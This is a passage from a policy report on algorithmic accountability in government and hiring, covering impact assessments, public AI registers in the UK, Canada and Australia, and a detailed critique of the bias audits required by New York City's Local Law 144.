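Participation is the weakest point. The questions about consultation carry only 10 of the 75 mitigation points. A department needs 60 points for the deduction and can earn 65 from the other questions, so it could qualify without scoring any points on consultation. The peer review guide recommends including people from affected groups but doesn't require it. It also lets departments choose and pay their reviewers, although it lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. The Allegheny evaluation had the same weakness.

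One office in the Treasury Board Secretariat coordinates the work by maintaining the questionnaire, advising departments and overseeing compliance. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that quality seemed to improve when lawyers and other specialists took part. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. The assessments alone don't show whether that department automates more decisions than others or is more diligent about publishing.

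### New Zealand's voluntary charter

New Zealand's statistics agency published the Algorithm Charter in July 2020 under an open government plan, according to Buddle Findlay's *Regulation of algorithm use in New Zealand government processes*. The charter is voluntary, so it fails the first check. Campaigners told the joint study's researchers that they wanted the charter to become law.

The charter does better than Canada's directive on scope and participation, at least as written. It recognises that even simple algorithms can do harm and considers their effects on groups, while the directive deals with decisions about individual clients. The charter also makes public participation a founding principle.

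But governments need to keep their principles up to date. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a later critique, argues that New Zealand's guidance has fallen behind, whereas Canada has updated its own and published separate advice on generative AI. The critique praises one addition, an impact assessment toolkit that begins with a short test of whether an algorithm needs a full assessment. Canada's approach gives outsiders more documents to examine, though this is not evidence that its decisions are fairer.

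### An assessment for NHS data

The Institute tried to build participation into an assessment of its own. In 2022 it published a design for the NHS AI Lab, which was planning a national collection of medical images for research and product development. Applicants seeking access to the images would describe the possible harms of their project, then discuss them with patients and members of the public. A committee would consider the results before deciding whether to grant it.

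The committee could refuse the data to an applicant whose assessment was poor, a consequence that many other assessments lack. The NHS in England announced that it would trial the process, but the announcement is not evidence that any applicant completed it or that the committee refused anyone access.

### Public registers since 2021

The UK has since provided some evidence on whether compulsion matters. In November 2021, it introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a public body's algorithmic tools. Use was voluntary at first, but the government later made it compulsory for central departments and began rolling out the requirement in March 2024.

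The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of which had appeared in the previous 12 months. The voluntary scheme had therefore produced about six in two and a half years. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125 in April 2026. Tesseract Academy's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

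The requirement was probably not the only cause of the increase. An official told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would immediately submit their records, so the people running the standard had to work through departments in stages. This fits the joint study's argument that a rule needs coordination to support it.

The requirement is also a government policy, not a law. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament in February 2026 that teams must promise to publish a record before they receive money for a tool within the policy's scope (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). This condition seems to offer a practical way to enforce a policy without legislation, but it gives the government more influence over new tools than over those it has already paid for.

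It is harder to say how complete the records are. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. It calls this "a full picture" of central government, but departments identified the tools themselves, and the claim excludes public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers. Murray also said that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use. Without such a count, outsiders can't calculate what share of tools has no record.

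It is also unclear whether the records have changed what the public knows or thinks. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated their effect on understanding and trust in March 2026, but its roadmap gives no results. The joint study had recommended that governments build in evaluation from the start. *Learn fast and build things*, the Institute's 2025 review of its research on public-sector AI, again called for better evidence of what works.

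Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were not easy to find or informative. An agency can therefore technically comply with a transparency rule and still fail the joint study's fourth check.

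Canada launched a register of federal AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, 44 per cent were still in development and 39 per cent were in operation. The total is not comparable with the UK's, because the British standard covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting it.

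The register fills some of the directive's gaps. For example, it includes a fraud-detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive exempts. But about a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret its results or spot its errors. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so they can't show that staff lacked training, but members of the public who want to challenge a decision lack the same information.

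The government had promised more than this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) describes a plan for a register that would explain how each model was trained and what the department had done about bias, privacy and quality. The government consulted the public on improvements between January and March 2026 and planned to finish a second version by the end of the year.

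## What happened when New York made audits compulsory

In 2020 the Institute and DataKind UK judged bias audits the best established of their four approaches. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

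Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using such a tool, and explain how to request an alternative process, though they need not offer one. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Lawmakers hoped that publicity would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools, and that applicants would make better-informed choices about where to apply.

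The Institute studied the first months of this regime with Data & Society, an American research institute. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked within it. *Auditing Work* (2024) concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

### The impact ratio

The required measure comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. In a hypothetical case with 500 applicants, the result might be:

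| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| Men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1.00 |

The law sets no pass mark. Employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. This employer could publish its 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

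US employment practice does have a benchmark, a rule of thumb from federal guidance called the four-fifths guideline. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may be discriminating and needs a closer look, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. The tool in the example would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the guideline, but auditors told Groves and colleagues they had to address it anyway because their clients worried about being sued.

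The ratio also ignores sample size. If the tool had selected 4 of 20 women and 9 of 30 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. One of the city's own worked examples has the same problem. The ratios for men and women are 1.00 and 0.98, and no racial group falls below 0.84. But auditors must also combine sex and race, and Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does, but must still report its numbers and justify the omission.

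For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median for all applicants. In a comment on the draft rule, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the company Holistic AI warned that scores bunched at two levels could make this measure misleading. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group get 40 points. The other men get 90 and the other women get 55. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even though an employer who interviews the 50 highest scorers will interview only men.

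### Which tools count

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40 per cent, and an interview and a written test at 30 per cent each, needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it probably doesn't, though the same software may do the same harm.

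The rule also excludes software whose inputs and weights people set entirely by hand, even if they set them to discriminate. Canada's directive does cover such software. The New York law also excludes tools that search a bank of CVs and select people to invite to apply, because the people they pass over have not yet applied.

Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments in the last round of consultation on the rule. Civil society groups wanted the "substantially assist" test removed, arguing that it would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral about the result. But auditors who earned their living from the law made the same complaint. One said a client's first concern was often whether an audit was worth paying for.

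### What auditors did

The interviewees did four different jobs, and some did more than one. Some prepared a company's data and paperwork for an audit. Others calculated the ratios and wrote the report, advised on how to reduce bias, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Two who offered preparation refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice.

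The city's definition of independence left room for this dispute. It disqualifies anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But it does not bar auditors from selling other services to the same client, and many of the interviewees audited companies they already worked with. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In support of looser rules, one auditor said that working closely with clients on their record-keeping made a better audit possible. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which appears to conflict with the rule's ban on auditors who work for the employer.

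Getting data was the other large problem. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party" and said their firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Despite their legal mandate, these auditors depended on the goodwill of vendors that had no duty to help them, whereas outside auditors like those behind *Gender Shades* needed nobody's permission.

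Even when auditors had access to data, they could not always trust it. One auditor said the guidance contained almost nothing about sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said people still inferred both from names. One client had no records of gender and assumed an even split because about half the US population is female. A ratio calculated from that assumption would not measure how the tool treats women.

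These accounts come from a small group. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. Auditors also gain if lawmakers extend audits or make data easier to get. But several described shortcuts that reflect badly on their own trade, which makes those parts of the interviews more believable.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For a companion study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

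Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have done an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where the students didn't look. A notice missing from the website might have been sent by email. Only some of these explanations would put an employer in breach. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

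Groves and colleagues searched separately and found 19 audits. In their discussion they refer to 19 employers, but five of the audits came from vendors, which the law doesn't cover. They regard the total as evidence of extremely low compliance, a reasonable suspicion in a city with thousands of employers, but nobody knows how many of those employers use a tool that meets the law's definition.

Nearly all the audits in the students' sample reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them. Withholding a bad result could save an employer money. At $1,500 a day, a year without a published audit would cost at most $547,500 if the city counted one violation a day. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring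 software in general, and any improvement in the ratios over time could simply reflect changes in which employers publish.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

New York's regulator could ask questions that a student could not, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it had not checked whether the helpline was capturing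 them.

The department had also reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These were only potential breaches, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large gap. The department had admitted that it lacked technical expertise but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office.

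This weakens one defence of the law, that few complaints meant few problems. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the employer gave the score more weight than the interview. If any did suspect a problem and call the helpline, their complaints would probably not have got any further.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations would move it closer to what the Institute calls regulatory inspection. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, says the department also has a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list their automated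 hiring tools.

New York's rules seem likely to stay the same for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, has no entries on hiring tools, though the city council could still amend the law. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027, but left out the compulsory audit. Employers there will have to tell people about the tool and the data it uses, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

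### Four recommendations

The Institute also used the New York research for *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy report for governments that want third-party audits of their own. In the research paper, Groves and colleagues make four recommendations, each responding to something that went wrong.

| What went wrong in New York | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|
| Only employers had duties, nothing had to follow from a bad result, and audits were scattered across company websites | Give vendors duties too, make audits a basis for enforcement, and have a regulator keep them all in one place |
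| Employers could decide that their own tools were exempt | Define key terms in favour of the people affected, choose measures that suit local law, and enforce the rules |
| Auditors disagreed about their role, and nobody supervised them | Set standards for independence and practice, and create a body to oversee auditors |
| Vendors withheld data, and auditors could choose favourable samples | Give auditors a legal route to the data and protect them from lawsuits |

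A central register would help outsiders most. Anyone could see which employers had filed an audit, and a regulator could start by asking the large employers that hadn't, though the register wouldn't reveal which employers had wrongly exempted themselves. A city would find it harder to impose duties on vendors, because it has limited powers over companies based elsewhere. A national legislature wouldn't have this difficulty.

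The recommendation on data only partly fits the evidence. Groves and colleagues discuss the rising price of access to platforms such as Reddit, and the risk that auditors who scrape websites will break anti-hacking laws. These are real obstacles to studying social media, but an auditor in New York needs records of whom a tool rejected and of their sex and race, which scraping can't provide. Requiring vendors to hand over those records would help much more.

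### Can auditors become a profession?

Governments may not pass such laws soon, so trying to improve the auditors first has some appeal. In July 2025 the Institute published *Going pro?* with the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. *Going pro?* is about AI assurance, the wider trade of testing and assessing AI systems to show others whether they can be trusted. It considers whether training, standards and certification could make practitioners reliable where regulation is weak.

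The New York interviews suggest that training and a professional body could solve part of the problem. The city doesn't approve auditors, so anyone who meets the independence test can do the work. Training would teach auditors not to make up a gender split. A professional body could set rules on sampling, decide whether an auditor may also advise the client, and expel members who cheat. Some interviewees were already borrowing from general assurance standards because they had none of their own.

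But a certified auditor still can't force a vendor to share data or stop an employer from deciding that its tool is exempt. Certification may not even bring auditors more business, because an employer that wants a clean report at a low price has no reason to choose a strict, certified auditor over a lenient one unless the law, an insurer or a large customer insists. Financial auditing combines professional qualifications with compulsory audits, rules on conflicts of interest and, in the United States, a public oversight board. Qualifications are the easiest of these to copy, and probably the least effective on their own.

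The British government has begun by trying to develop the auditing profession. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department planned to bring together organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for possible professional certification, and to work out what information assurers need from the companies they assess. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These plans address two of the weaknesses in New York, the lack of standards for auditors and their trouble getting information. However, the roadmap did not oblige any company to commission an audit or open its records to an assurer, so it relied on companies' cooperation.

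### Audits as cover

Some critics think that weak audits are worse than none. An employer can choose and pay the auditor, supply the data, publish a ratio above 0.8 and then describe its tool as independently audited for bias. The law does not require the audit to cover age, disability or religion, or to test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. But a rejected applicant may see the word "audited" and decide not to complain, and other employers may buy the tool because of it. Politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in stricter rules. Without the audit, people would at least have remained suspicious. On this view, a better formula would not help much, because the trouble lies in who chooses the auditor, who sees the data and what happens after a bad result.

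Much of the New York evidence is consistent with this objection, as is the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, in which auditors passed some platforms on thin evidence. But neither study of Local Law 144 documents an employer using a clean audit to protect a discriminatory tool. Such a case would be hard to find when so little is public, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

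Imperfect audits also have some merit. Published ratios can support a lawsuit or an investigation, although one interviewee thought the burden of proof on an applicant would be impossibly high. Another said the law had made clients document their systems and discuss them internally. Employers have never had to publish comparable figures for recruiters who skim CVs by hand. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to be made if later ones are to be better.

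Groves and colleagues accept most of the criticism. They found that transparency alone did not stop employers from using biased tools, and that auditors put their clients' needs before applicants' needs. These findings agree with the Institute's earlier work, which in 2020 described bias audits as narrow and in 2021 asked for stronger powers to obtain data. But they want to repair compulsory audits rather than abandon them, and their proposals partly answer the objection. If a bad result had consequences, an employer could no longer publish it and keep using the tool. An oversight body could discipline an auditor who let a client choose the sample.

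However, the employer would still choose and pay the auditor under these proposals, and tougher consequences would make this conflict of interest worse. An employer has limited reason to manipulate the data while a ratio of 0.67 causes only some embarrassment. If that ratio meant withdrawing the tool, both the employer and an auditor hoping for next year's contract would have much more to gain from a favourable sample. A regulator could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself or drawing the sample directly from the vendor's records, much as Ofcom can specify its own tests of online platforms.
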